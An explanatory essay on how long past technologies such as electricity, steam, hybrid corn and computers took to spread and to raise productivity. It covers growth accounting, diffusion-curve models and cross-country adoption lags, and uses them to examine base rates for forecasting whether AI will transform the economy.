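# The lag between a technology's arrival and its transformation of society, and what it does to base rates for AI

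## What separates a technology that works from one that has changed the economy?

Most technologies that reshaped economic life took decades to do it. Americans could buy electric power from 1882, but American factories did not become markedly more productive until the 1920s. Steam engines and computers also spread for a long time before economic growth figures rose. These delays matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because one common way to estimate whether AI will transform society is to count how often earlier technologies did. Such a count needs separate dates for when each technology started to work and when it changed the economy. It also needs a way to handle technologies that work but have not yet changed the economy.

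### From invention to transformation

A technology's path can be divided into six stages. Invention is the first demonstration that something can be done. Arrival is the date the technology first works in commercial use. Adoption is when a particular country or firm takes it up, and intensity of use is how much they then use it. A mill with one electric lamp and a mill with a motor on every loom have both adopted electricity, but the second uses it more intensively. The fifth stage is a measurable effect on productivity among heavy users. The last, transformation, is a lasting rise in productivity growth across the whole economy attributable to the technology.

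Electricity is the case economists know best, and its stages look like this:

| Stage | Electricity | Years before 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Michael Faraday discovers electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the generator, in 1831 | 89 |
| Arrival | Commercial power goes on sale in the United States in 1882 | 38 |
| Adoption | Electricity supplies 4% of the horsepower in American factories in 1899 | 21 |
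| Intensity of use | Electricity supplies 50% of factory horsepower in 1919 | 1 |
| Effect on productivity | Productivity growth in factories jumps from under 1% a year to over 5% in 1919–29 | – |
| Transformation | Output per hour in the whole economy grows 2.4% a year in 1919–29, up from 1.9% over the two decades before | – |

Most of these dates come from Edquist and Henrekson's *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (2006), which puts the lag at 40 to 50 years from the first commercial power stations. Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts from the 1830s in the speech *The AI Moment* (2026) and gets nearly 100 years. They agree about the history, but Daly's earlier starting point roughly doubles the lag.

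The start date for electricity is a matter of judgment. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, point out that usable electric power needed the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and transmission lines, and that none of them was the critical invention. They also note that the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau start the electric era in 1894, which would cut the lag to about 26 years. The halfway date is nearly as open to judgment. Electricity reached half of factory horsepower in 1919 if one includes current that factories generated for themselves. Counting only motors that ran on purchased current, Edquist and Henrekson place the halfway mark at the end of the 1920s. Arrival is still the most useful starting point for comparing technologies, since a first commercial sale is easier to date than a first idea, but any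 single figure for the lag depends on choices like these.

### How economists measure the effect

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more equipment, and it also rises when the same workers with the same equipment produce more. Growth accounting is the method for telling the two apart. In the standard version, which Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth Accounting in Economic History*, set out, output $Y$ depends on labour $L$, capital $K$ and a term $A$ for everything else:

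$$Y = A\,L^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and one third is a good approximation for long-run work. Dividing by $L$ and taking growth rates gives

$$\text{growth of } Y/L = \alpha \times \text{growth of } K/L + \text{growth of } A$$

The growth of $A$ is total factor productivity growth. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it by subtracting capital's contribution from the growth in output per hour. Suppose output per hour grows by 2 percent in a year and capital per hour by 3 percent. Capital contributes a third of 3 percent, or 1 percentage point, and total factor productivity contributes the other point.

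Crafts and Woltjer's figures for the United States also include a term for a better educated and more skilled workforce. From 1919 to 1929, output per hour grew 2.37 percent a year. Extra capital contributed 0.27 percentage points, the better workforce 0.46 and total factor productivity 1.63 (the parts sum to 2.36 because of rounding). In the decade before, total factor productivity had contributed only 0.64 points.

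That jump does not prove that electricity caused it, because the remainder also includes economies of scale, fuller use of existing plant and measurement error. To isolate a single technology's effect, economists add the contribution of the capital goods that embody it to productivity growth in the industry that makes it, weighted by that industry's size relative to the economy. For American electricity, this gives 0.10 points a year in 1899–1919 and 0.14 in 1919–29. Crafts and Woltjer also report a higher figure of 0.37 for the 1920s, which includes estimated gains from reorganising factories around electric motors. Growth in output per hour sped up by about 0.5 points between the two periods. Electricity therefore accounts for about a twelfth of the acceleration on the narrower measure, and a little over half on the broader one if factories gained nothing from reorganising before 1919.

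This is a wide range for the standard example of a transforming technology. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) provides evidence for the upper part of it. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries after 1919, which fits a common cause better than a set of unrelated inventions. But David and Wright do not think electricity was the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had reason to reorganise work however their machines were powered. Historians who say that electricity transformed the American economy are relying partly on a judgement about how much of the change it caused, and the same will be true of claims about any later technology.

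### General purpose technologies

Economists call the technologies with the widest reach general purpose technologies. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave them three characteristics: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they make invention more productive in the industries that use them. The electric motor is an example of the third. Besides saving energy, it let engineers design better factories, and the new designs were themselves inventions.

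In 1998, Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed four criteria for a general purpose technology. It must have wide scope for improvement, apply across a broad range of uses, be usable in many different products and processes, and strongly complement other existing or potential technologies. Their list ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and included ways of organising work such as mass production. David and Wright thought the list too long and doubted that history contained so many separate revolutions. Edquist and Henrekson are more selective, arguing that since the eve of the Industrial Revolution only the steam engine, the internal combustion engine and electrification can rival information and communications technology (computers, software and telecommunications) in importance.

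Edquist and Henrekson also write that the framework suffers from "ex post bias", because economists apply the label "general purpose technology" after they have seen which technologies mattered. If only technologies that raised growth can get the label, then every general purpose technology has raised growth, and we can't use their record to estimate the chances that a new technology will.

Bekar and colleagues, the same three economists writing two decades after their first list, define the class by what a technology is like and how other technologies depend on it. They deliberately leave its effect on the economy out of the definition, so that one can ask whether such technologies raise growth. Their test case is the laser, which qualifies because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it and many later developments would have been impossible without it. Yet lasers never disrupted the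 wider economy, because they fitted easily into the way firms already worked.

This answers only part of the complaint, because their definition still requires a technology to be widely used across most of the economy, which also becomes clear only late. Hydrogen fuel cells, by their account, have many of the right characteristics but stay off the list because nobody has made them efficient enough to spread. The electronic computer was clearly a general purpose technology by 1990 but clearly not in 1950, so a forecaster who consulted a list of such technologies in 1950 would not have found it there.

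### Two bars for transformation

How often technologies are transformative depends on what counts as transformation. The lower bar is the one already given, a lasting rise in economy-wide productivity growth. This bar excludes a common kind of success, a temporary rise in growth. According to *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), the light bulb raised productivity growth while it was spreading, but the effect faded once the market was saturated. Output per hour stayed permanently higher but went back to growing at the old rate.

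No technology raises growth forever, so in practice the bar has to be something like a decade or more of faster growth. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 that past booms from general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Compounding this gain leaves output per hour about 10 to 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

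Three technologies have a good claim to meet this standard. The British steam engine met it late, adding only 0.014 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 1760 and 1830, but 0.30 points between 1830 and 1870. Information technology contributed 1.50 points a year in the United States in 1995–2004, about double its contribution over the previous two decades. Its contribution then fell to 0.64, which weakens its claim to a "lasting" rise. Electricity meets the standard if we accept the generous attribution. The half-point acceleration of the 1920s is smaller than Syverson's range, but American growth in output per hour stayed at or above the 1920s rate in each later period that Crafts and Woltjer list up to 1973. The internal combustion engine probably belongs here too. Edquist and Henrekson rank it with the others but did not study it, because the literature was thin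 and its spread largely coincided with electrification.

Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy set a stricter bar in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people who encountered this definition thought it meant a much smaller change. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those around the world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" that people associate with electricity and computers.

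No single modern technology has changed the nature of civilisation as farming did. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) say directly that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine did so alone. Steam comes closest, but they treat the industrial revolution as a broader shift that included steam and coal.

The stricter bar does not require faster growth than the lower one. During the industrial revolution, which now defines the stricter bar, British output per hour grew 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800, 0.3 percent in 1800–1830 and 1.1 percent in 1830–1860. Even the last rate is slower than American growth during the slump of 1973–1989, which was 1.5 percent. The period was exceptional because growth became self-sustaining and continued for two centuries. An observer in 1830 with perfect statistics would have seen steam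 fail the lower bar.

One way for AI systems to meet Karnofsky's second, more detailed definition is to be *capable* of performing, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. A system could pass that test before anybody had put it to work, so this definition tests for arrival, whereas the first tests for transformation. Muehlhauser adds that Open Philanthropy's forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 did not require the full impact to have happened by then. Transformative AI in this sense could therefore arrive by 2036 even if faster growth came only after the full lag.

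### Base rates and the cases that are still open

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. It depends heavily on which cases one accepts as comparable, known as the reference class. Karnofsky counts two revolutions in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. Using the whole span gives a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, or 0.4 percent over twenty years. Using only the last 300 years gives 1 in 300, or about 6.5 percent over twenty years, though any window that starts shortly before the event it counts will give a high figure. Karnofsky made neither calculation himself. He used the two events to argue that nobody should dismiss a third as unprecedented, and based his own 10 percent estimate mainly on detailed discussions with AI researchers.

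Both of those calculations use years as the cases. If technologies are the cases instead, the reference class might be Edquist and Henrekson's short list. They chose those technologies for their importance, so nearly all of them cleared the lower bar. Or the reference class might be every technology that Bekar and colleagues think is a general purpose technology or had the potential to become one. That includes lasers, biotechnology, nanotechnology and hydrogen fuel cells, none of which has yet raised growth across an economy the way electricity did.

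Those four may be pending cases rather than failures, as electricity was in 1909. It had been on sale for 27 years and supplied 21 percent of factory horsepower, and factory productivity had been growing slowly for two decades. Electricity was still spreading but had not yet transformed the economy. A tally made that year that counted it as a failure would have lowered the base rate for every later technology, and the entry would have been wrong within about fifteen years. Counting it as a success because it was promising would have set a rule that also counts hydrogen fuel cells as a success. How one counts pending cases can therefore change the base rate substantially.

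## What shape does the spread of a technology follow, and what can early data show?

Since the 1950s, economists have measured how fast technologies spread. A diffusion curve plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time, and in most finished cases it is roughly S-shaped. A few people adopt the technology, growth accelerates, and then it slows as willing newcomers run out. The share at which the curve levels off is its ceiling. The S-shape is much less help in judging how far a technology that is still spreading will go, because the early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling.

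### Hybrid corn

Iowa farmers planted hybrid corn, seed bred by crossing selected inbred lines, on 6 percent of their corn land in 1935 and on 90 percent in 1940. Alabama did not reach even a tenth of its eventual level until about 1948. To find out why, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, collected the share of corn acreage under hybrids, year by year, for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He then fitted a logistic curve to each series:

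$$Y = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $Y$ is the share of acreage under hybrids in year $t$, and $K$ is the ceiling. (The letters no longer stand for output and capital, as they did in growth accounting.) The number $b$ sets how steeply the curve climbs, and $a$ slides the whole curve earlier or later. The yearly increase in the share is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = bY\left(1-\frac{Y}{K}\right)$$

When $Y$ is small the bracket is close to 1, so the share grows exponentially at rate $b$. As $Y$ approaches $K$ the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The share gains the most per unit of time when it is at half the ceiling $K$.

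The formula also gives the time a technology needs to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Rearranging it produces

$$\ln\frac{Y}{K-Y} = a+bt$$

At 10 percent of the ceiling the left side is $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or −2.197, and at 90 percent it is +2.197. The right side therefore has to rise by 4.39, which takes $4.39/b$ years. That is 44 years at $b = 0.1$ and 15 years at $b = 0.3$. Hybrid corn was faster almost everywhere:

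| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | $b$ | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes most of these differences to profit. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn to sell to. Good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers could hardly have started sooner. Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn everywhere, so farmers gained more bushels where harvests were already large.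 The ceiling on adoption was low where many farmers would have lost money by switching.

Griliches estimated each ceiling, $K$, by plotting the series on special graph paper and trying different values until the points fell roughly on a straight line. He threw out all observations below 5 percent of the ceiling because their percentage errors were too large. This method works for a curve that is nearly complete, but a forecaster looking at a new technology has only the kind of early observations that Griliches threw out.

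### Twelve industrial innovations

In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield asked the same question about firms, using twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that an important innovation took 5 to 10 years on average to reach half the firms in its industry, though the time varied widely. Mansfield fitted a logistic curve to each innovation to measure how fast it spread. Profitability and the cost of the equipment accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed.

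Firms often kept using an old technology for years after adopting its replacement. In a later study, Mansfield found that more than 70 percent of 30 randomly chosen railroads took over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives, and a tenth took over fourteen.

Mansfield and Griliches both studied technologies that had already spread. Their work gives good estimates of how long a successful technology takes to spread and what speeds it up, but it does not measure how often a technology with a promising start stalls.

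### Why the curve bends

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, lists several rival explanations for the S-shape. The best known treats adoption like an epidemic. People learn about a technology from those who already have it, so adoption grows slowly while users are few, quickly when many users can pass on their experience to many non-users, and slowly again when few non-users remain.

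Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned this idea into a widely used model in 1969. If $n$ people have adopted so far and $N$ eventually will, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{n}{N}\right)(N-n)$$

The coefficient of innovation, $p$, measures people's tendency to adopt on their own, and the coefficient of imitation, $q$, measures their tendency to copy existing users. If a product will eventually have a million users, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.4$, people initially adopt it at a rate of 10,000 a year, all without imitation. By the time 100,000 people have the product, the rate is 45,000 a year, of which 36,000 comes from imitation. The rate reaches 105,000 a year when half the eventual users have adopted, then falls to 37,000 when only 100,000 have yet to do so. With $p$ set to zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with $b = q$.

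Adoption can also follow an S-shape when firms don't learn from one another. Firms may differ in how much they would gain from a technology, with most in the middle and a few at either extreme. If the price falls steadily, the few firms with the most to gain buy first, the large middle group buys as the price falls to what the technology is worth to them, and the few with the least to gain buy last. Economists call this a rank or probit model.

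In a third group of explanations, later adopters gain less than earlier ones. In some, each adopter's lower production costs push down the industry's prices, which leaves less profit for the next adopter. In others, early adopters get the best sites and staff. In both cases, adoption stops when the next firm would no longer gain from it.

The corn evidence supports more than one of these. Profit explains much of the difference between regions, which fits the rank model. But Griliches also reports that farmers doubted the new seed at first, and that almost none used it for all their corn the first time they tried it, which suggests learning. The shape of the curve cannot show which process produced it. Mansfield derived the logistic by taking a general relationship between past and future adoption and dropping all but its simplest terms, so quite different processes could give roughly the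 same curve. Metcalfe adds that profitability, equipment costs and the ceiling can all change as a technology spreads, in which case even a process that is logistic at every moment need not trace a logistic curve.

The choice of explanation matters most for predicting the ceiling on adoption. If people hold back because they don't know about the technology, nearly everyone who could use it will eventually adopt it. If many possible users would lose by adopting, adoption will stay where it is until the technology gets cheaper or better.

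### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Imagine two products that start out identically, both with $b = 0.3$. One will level off at 20 percent of possible users and the other at 90 percent. This is how they compare before and after the date at which the smaller one reaches 2 percent:

| Years from that date | Share of users, ceiling 20% | Share of users, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
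| −5 | 0.48% | 0.49% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| +5 | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| +10 | 13.8% | 29.8% |
| +15 | 18.2% | 62.1% |
| +20 | 19.6% | 81.8% |

At year 0, a niche product that is about to stall looks almost the same as a technology that will reach nearly everyone. The ceiling affects growth only through the term $1 - Y/K$, which is 0.90 for the niche product and 0.98 for the other, so they are growing at 27 and 29 percent a year. A survey of 1,000 people that finds 2 percent using a product has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, more than twice the difference in adoption between the two. Both are fairly fast technologies, and at $b = 0.1$ each five-year step in the table would take fifteen years.

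If the logistic were exactly right, better measurement would help, since three perfect observations are enough to determine its three parameters. But *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Two such curves with different ceilings can be identical until the lower one reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. Real technologies could easily behave this way. The first users tend to be enthusiasts, and if they differ from the majority, data about them don't show when the majority will stop adopting.

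Early data can show only so much, even when the model is known to be correct. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) consider a forecaster who knows that the Bass model holds, knows how strongly people imitate one another, and sees every adoption. Because individual decisions are partly random, this forecaster still cannot estimate the eventual number of users $N$ until roughly $N^{2/3}$ people have adopted. For a million eventual users, that means about 10,000, or 1 percent. But when imitation drives adoption, reaching 10,000 takes about two thirds of the time to the peak in new adoptions, because growth from one user to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases and growth to the peak, at half a million, takes a little under six. Forecasters with ordinary data need to wait longer. Baek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which estimates of the eventual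 number of users swung dramatically even halfway through the spread.

The errors also tend to be underestimates of the ceiling. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured this bias by running 10,000 simulations of technologies with known ceilings and fitting a curve to the early part of each. With data up to 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value. At that stage, a technology that would eventually reach 90 percent of users would typically be projected to stop at about 36 percent. The bias lasted until 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible, although the estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout. Anyone who used such fits to sort pending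 cases would therefore mistake many future successes for failures.

There is also serious evidence that early data can support long-range forecasts. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their diffusion curves had very similar shapes. Forecasts based on this common pattern were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and starting from 5 percent diffusion. This is consistent with the limit that Baek and colleagues proved, which applies to methods that use only a product's own record and allows for better estimates from outside information. A factor of two would also be enough to separate the two products in the table, since doubling 20 gives 40 and halving 90 gives 45.

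But all 120 technologies are mature, and the data cleaning in Wagenvoort's thesis kept only series that cover a complete S-curve. The accuracy figure therefore applies to technologies that finished their curves, and we don't know whether a technology that is still spreading will finish its own. Even for solar power, which has decades of good data, the 90 percent interval for output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range.

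Wind and solar also fit the smooth curve less well than one might expect. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) describes their growth as a long steady phase interrupted by pulses of acceleration and deceleration. In its tests on past data, measures based on these phases made better predictions than fitted S-curves. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, recommends treating S-curves as regularities in the data, with no law or causal mechanism behind them. Griliches took a similar view in 1957, calling his curves a summary device only somewhat more sophisticated than an average.

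### Ceilings that stay low, and ceilings that move

Some technologies level off at a low share. By 1959 nearly all the corn planted in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the hybrid share had settled at about 30 to 60 percent. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. The same technology, with the same percentage advantage, had taken over Iowa in five years.

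A low ceiling can rise. Griliches expected ceilings to shift with better hybrids, a better market for corn or large changes in acreage. In 1957 he fitted a ceiling of 53 percent for Louisiana, and three years later he described the South as still moving towards something like 70 to 80 percent.

The electric car is a more dramatic case. Electric cars competed with steam and petrol cars in American cities around 1900, had nearly disappeared by the 1930s, and became a mass-market product only in the 2010s, after batteries had improved greatly. An analyst in 1935 would have had good reason to record them as a failed technology. When Wagenvoort corrected the downward bias in curves fitted to recent electric vehicle data, the corrected curves pointed to continued growth.

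### Counting how much people use a technology

All of these curves measure a share, which cannot exceed 100 percent. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, and finds that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once intensity of use is also measured. Its data count quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of telephones in a country or the tons of steel it makes in a particular type of furnace (Comin and Mestieri, 2010, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*). A household can connect to the electricity grid only once, but it can go on using more electricity for decades afterwards.

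Economists therefore fit such data with a curve that has no ceiling. In the version that Fink and colleagues use, the logarithm of use rises quickly in the years after a technology reaches a country, then settles into steady growth. Hybrid corn could follow a logistic curve because the area farmers could plant was nearly fixed, which limited how far hybrids could spread.

Even a complete diffusion curve supports only limited conclusions, because it tracks first use. If 90 percent of firms have adopted a technology, few are left to start using it, but the growth in use that raises productivity may have hardly begun. A count of AI users likewise doesn't measure how much they use AI.

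The other four facts in the 2006 paper compare countries. For a typical technology, use varies between countries about five times as much as income per person does. Countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. The gaps between them close at an average rate of 4 percent a year, and they have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

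## How long do countries take to adopt a new technology?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate that countries adopt a new technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Later studies of more technologies estimated 41 and 42 years. The 45-year figure measures the wait until a country first adopts a technology, not the further time the technology needs to change the economy. The average also includes many countries that adopted most technologies late.

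### Dating adoption from the shape of a curve

Few countries have a record of when someone there first used a telephone or a truck, but many have yearly totals, such as telephones in service or tons of rail freight. Comin and Hobijn work backwards from those totals to estimate when each technology was first used. They describe the full method in their 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the article.

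They treat a technology as a stream of versions, each a little better than the last. A country that has just adopted steamships has few kinds of them, so each new kind adds a lot and use grows fast. Once it has many kinds, one more adds little, and growth settles down to a steady rate. If use is still growing unusually fast for a country's income, the country probably started recently. Leaving out the terms for income, the equation is

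$$\ln m = k + g\,t + c\,\ln(t-T)$$

Here $m$ is the amount of use in year $t$, $T$ is the year of adoption, $g$ is the long-run trend, $c$ sets the strength of the early burst, and $k$ is a constant for each country. The growth rate of use is then

$$g + \frac{c}{t-T}$$

Suppose $c$ is 1. Use then grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the long-run trend ten years after adoption, 2 points faster after fifty years, and 1 point faster after a hundred. If a country's telephone use was growing 2 points a year faster than trend in 1950, the equation implies that the country adopted telephones in 1900. Growth 10 points faster than trend would imply adoption in 1940.

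The constant $k$ absorbs how much a country uses the technology, so having few telephones does not by itself make a country a late adopter. Comin and Hobijn estimate $g$ and $c$ from American data, which they consider the most reliable, and apply those values to every other country. The adoption lag is $T$ minus the year of invention.

### Steamships in four countries

Comin and Hobijn measure the adoption lag for steam and motor ships from 1788, the year of the first American patent on a steamboat design. Their data are the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet.

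| Country | Estimated adoption | Years after 1788 | Share of the variation in tonnage that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 | 95% |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 | 96% |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 | 14% |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 | 85% |

The American curve was already fairly flat early in the record, so its estimated date is very early. Argentina's curve was steeper in most years, and Japan's was steeper still. The model fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. Nigeria's date refers to its own fleet, so foreign steamers calling at Nigerian ports before 1959 do not count.

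These dates are not years of first use. Comin and Hobijn count electricity from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened on Pearl Street in New York, yet they estimate a lag of about 20 years for the United States itself. They date Britain's adoption of passenger railways to around 1930, roughly a century after the trains started running. The method is most likely to go wrong when a country's records begin long after adoption, because by then the curve is nearly straight and many starting dates fit it about equally well. Even when the method works, it gives a typical delay across all versions of a technology, so a country that bought the first version at once and the later ones slowly would still have a long lag.

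### What goes into the average

Comin and Hobijn had more than ten years of data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology. They discarded 397 of the resulting estimates, or 31 percent, because they implied that the country adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. They dropped another 45 as too imprecise and kept 836. Some of the bad estimates came from noisy data, some from series that started too late, and some from countries where decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the usual pattern. The test removes impossibly early dates but not dates that are too late, so the average lag is probably somewhat too long.

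The 836 estimated adoption lags have a mean of 47 years in the working paper (45 in the published article), a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. A tenth are 9 years or less, and a tenth are 101 or more. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries account for 18 percent.

The mean lag therefore depends heavily on which technologies are included. The eleven dating from 1788 to 1950 have an average lag of about 60 years, weighted by the number of countries. For the four newer ones (personal computers, mobile phones, MRI scanners and the internet), the average is about 12 years. A different selection could have produced a mean almost anywhere between 12 and 60 years.

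The mean is also a poor guide to the leading economies. A simple average across the 15 technologies gives a lag of about 21 years for the United States, compared with 46 for all countries. Even 21 years is probably too high, because it includes a 57-year lag for American passenger railways.

### Poorer countries caught up in timing but fell behind in use

Adopting technology late lowers a country's income. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the productivity of the best available technology grows 1.4 percent a year, and the extra capital this attracts raises the effect on income to 2 percent. Each additional year of lag therefore lowers income per person by about 2 percent, so a country 35 years behind the United States would be about half as rich. Comin and Hobijn compare these predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries and conclude that lags account for at least a quarter of the differences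 in income.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2017, the manuscript of an article published in 2018) added intensity of use to the analysis. A longer adoption lag moves a country's whole curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down, so Comin and Mestieri could estimate both from the same data. They found an average lag of 42 years across 25 technologies and 139 countries. They then compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest.

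In the fitted trends, the gap between Western and other countries narrowed for adoption lags but widened for intensity of use. For a technology invented in 1820, the adoption lag was about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1980, it was about 11 years and 15, so the gap had shrunk from 42 years to about 4. But intensity of use in the other countries fell from about 55 percent of the Western level for technologies invented in 1820 to about 25 percent for those invented in 1980.

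Comin and Mestieri put the trends into a model of economic growth to see how they could have affected incomes. The model assumes that the best available technology began to improve much faster in 1765, the year James Watt developed his steam engine. In the model, Western growth stays at its old rate until about 1830 and reaches 2 percent a year by 1900. Growth elsewhere takes off around 1870 and is still only 1.5 percent a year in 2000.

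In the simulation, the income gap between Western and other countries widens by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap widened by a factor of 3.9, as Western income per person rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times that of other countries. Adoption lags account for about half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shortening lags alone would have helped the poorer countries catch up, but the growing gap in intensity of use outweighed this effect. If intensity had not diverged, the simulated income ratio would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

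This exercise shows that differences in technology use were large enough to produce most of the divergence, but it does not prove that they caused it, since poor countries also buy less of everything. Comin and Mestieri allow for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they let demand rise faster than income, as their data suggest it does, the model still reproduces 67 percent of the divergence, down from 75 percent. They have no explanation for why intensity diverged.

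### The 2026 estimates

The most recent figures come from Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag is 41 years and the median is 36. They kept 57 percent of their estimates.

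| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag (years) | Middle 80% of countries | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning cotton | 1779, mule spindle | 117 | 35 to 171 | 25 |
| Electricity | 1882, first commercial power station | 49 | 19 to 71 | 73 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | 56 | 39 to 65 | 35 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 | 36 to 38 | 21 |
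| Internet | 1983, its basic communication protocol | 6 | 1 to 9 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 | −1 to 4 | 32 |

Solar power has a longer average lag than electricity, although its lag is measured from a date 72 years later. The negative number for 4G means that in at least a tenth of the countries, the estimated adoption date came before the launch. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Hobijn, accept dates up to ten years before the invention to allow for error. This allowance hardly matters for spindles, but it is five times the average lag for 4G.

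On average, developing economies use these technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. The figure is 24 percent for cars and 28 percent for telephones. Fink and colleagues report a reversal for the newest technologies, with 110 percent for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. But their mobile data count everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The reversal therefore shows that developing countries have built networks widely, but it is weaker evidence of how much their people and firms use them.

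### Adoption comes well before transformation

The 45-year average adoption lag is close to the 40 to 50 years that electricity took to raise American productivity growth after the first power stations opened, but the two figures measure different things. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted electricity around 1902 and the average country around 1939. American factories had their productivity boom in the 1920s, so the United States had already been through the transformation before the average country adopted electricity.

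A country can adopt a technology without using it much. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as other countries did. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year the Model T went on sale. The countries more than 50 years behind the United States in electricity generated too little to keep one 60-watt bulb lit for each inhabitant. In 2000, a third of countries had fewer personal computers per person than the United States had in 1981.

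Faster adoption does not necessarily bring economic gains sooner. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted personal computers in about 1981, about 14 years before the surge in productivity growth from information technology began in 1995. *Tech disruptions can inform the economic impact of AI*, an article by the consultancy EY, nevertheless infers faster gains from faster adoption. It notes that adoption used to take several decades and took about ten years in the computer age, and suggests that generative AI could therefore lift the economy within three to five years.

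### Has adoption sped up?

Comin and Hobijn found that the lag before countries adopted a technology fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, at nearly the same pace before and after 1950. They add that this trend cannot continue forever. The internet's average lag in their data was 8 years, and at that rate the lag would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002.

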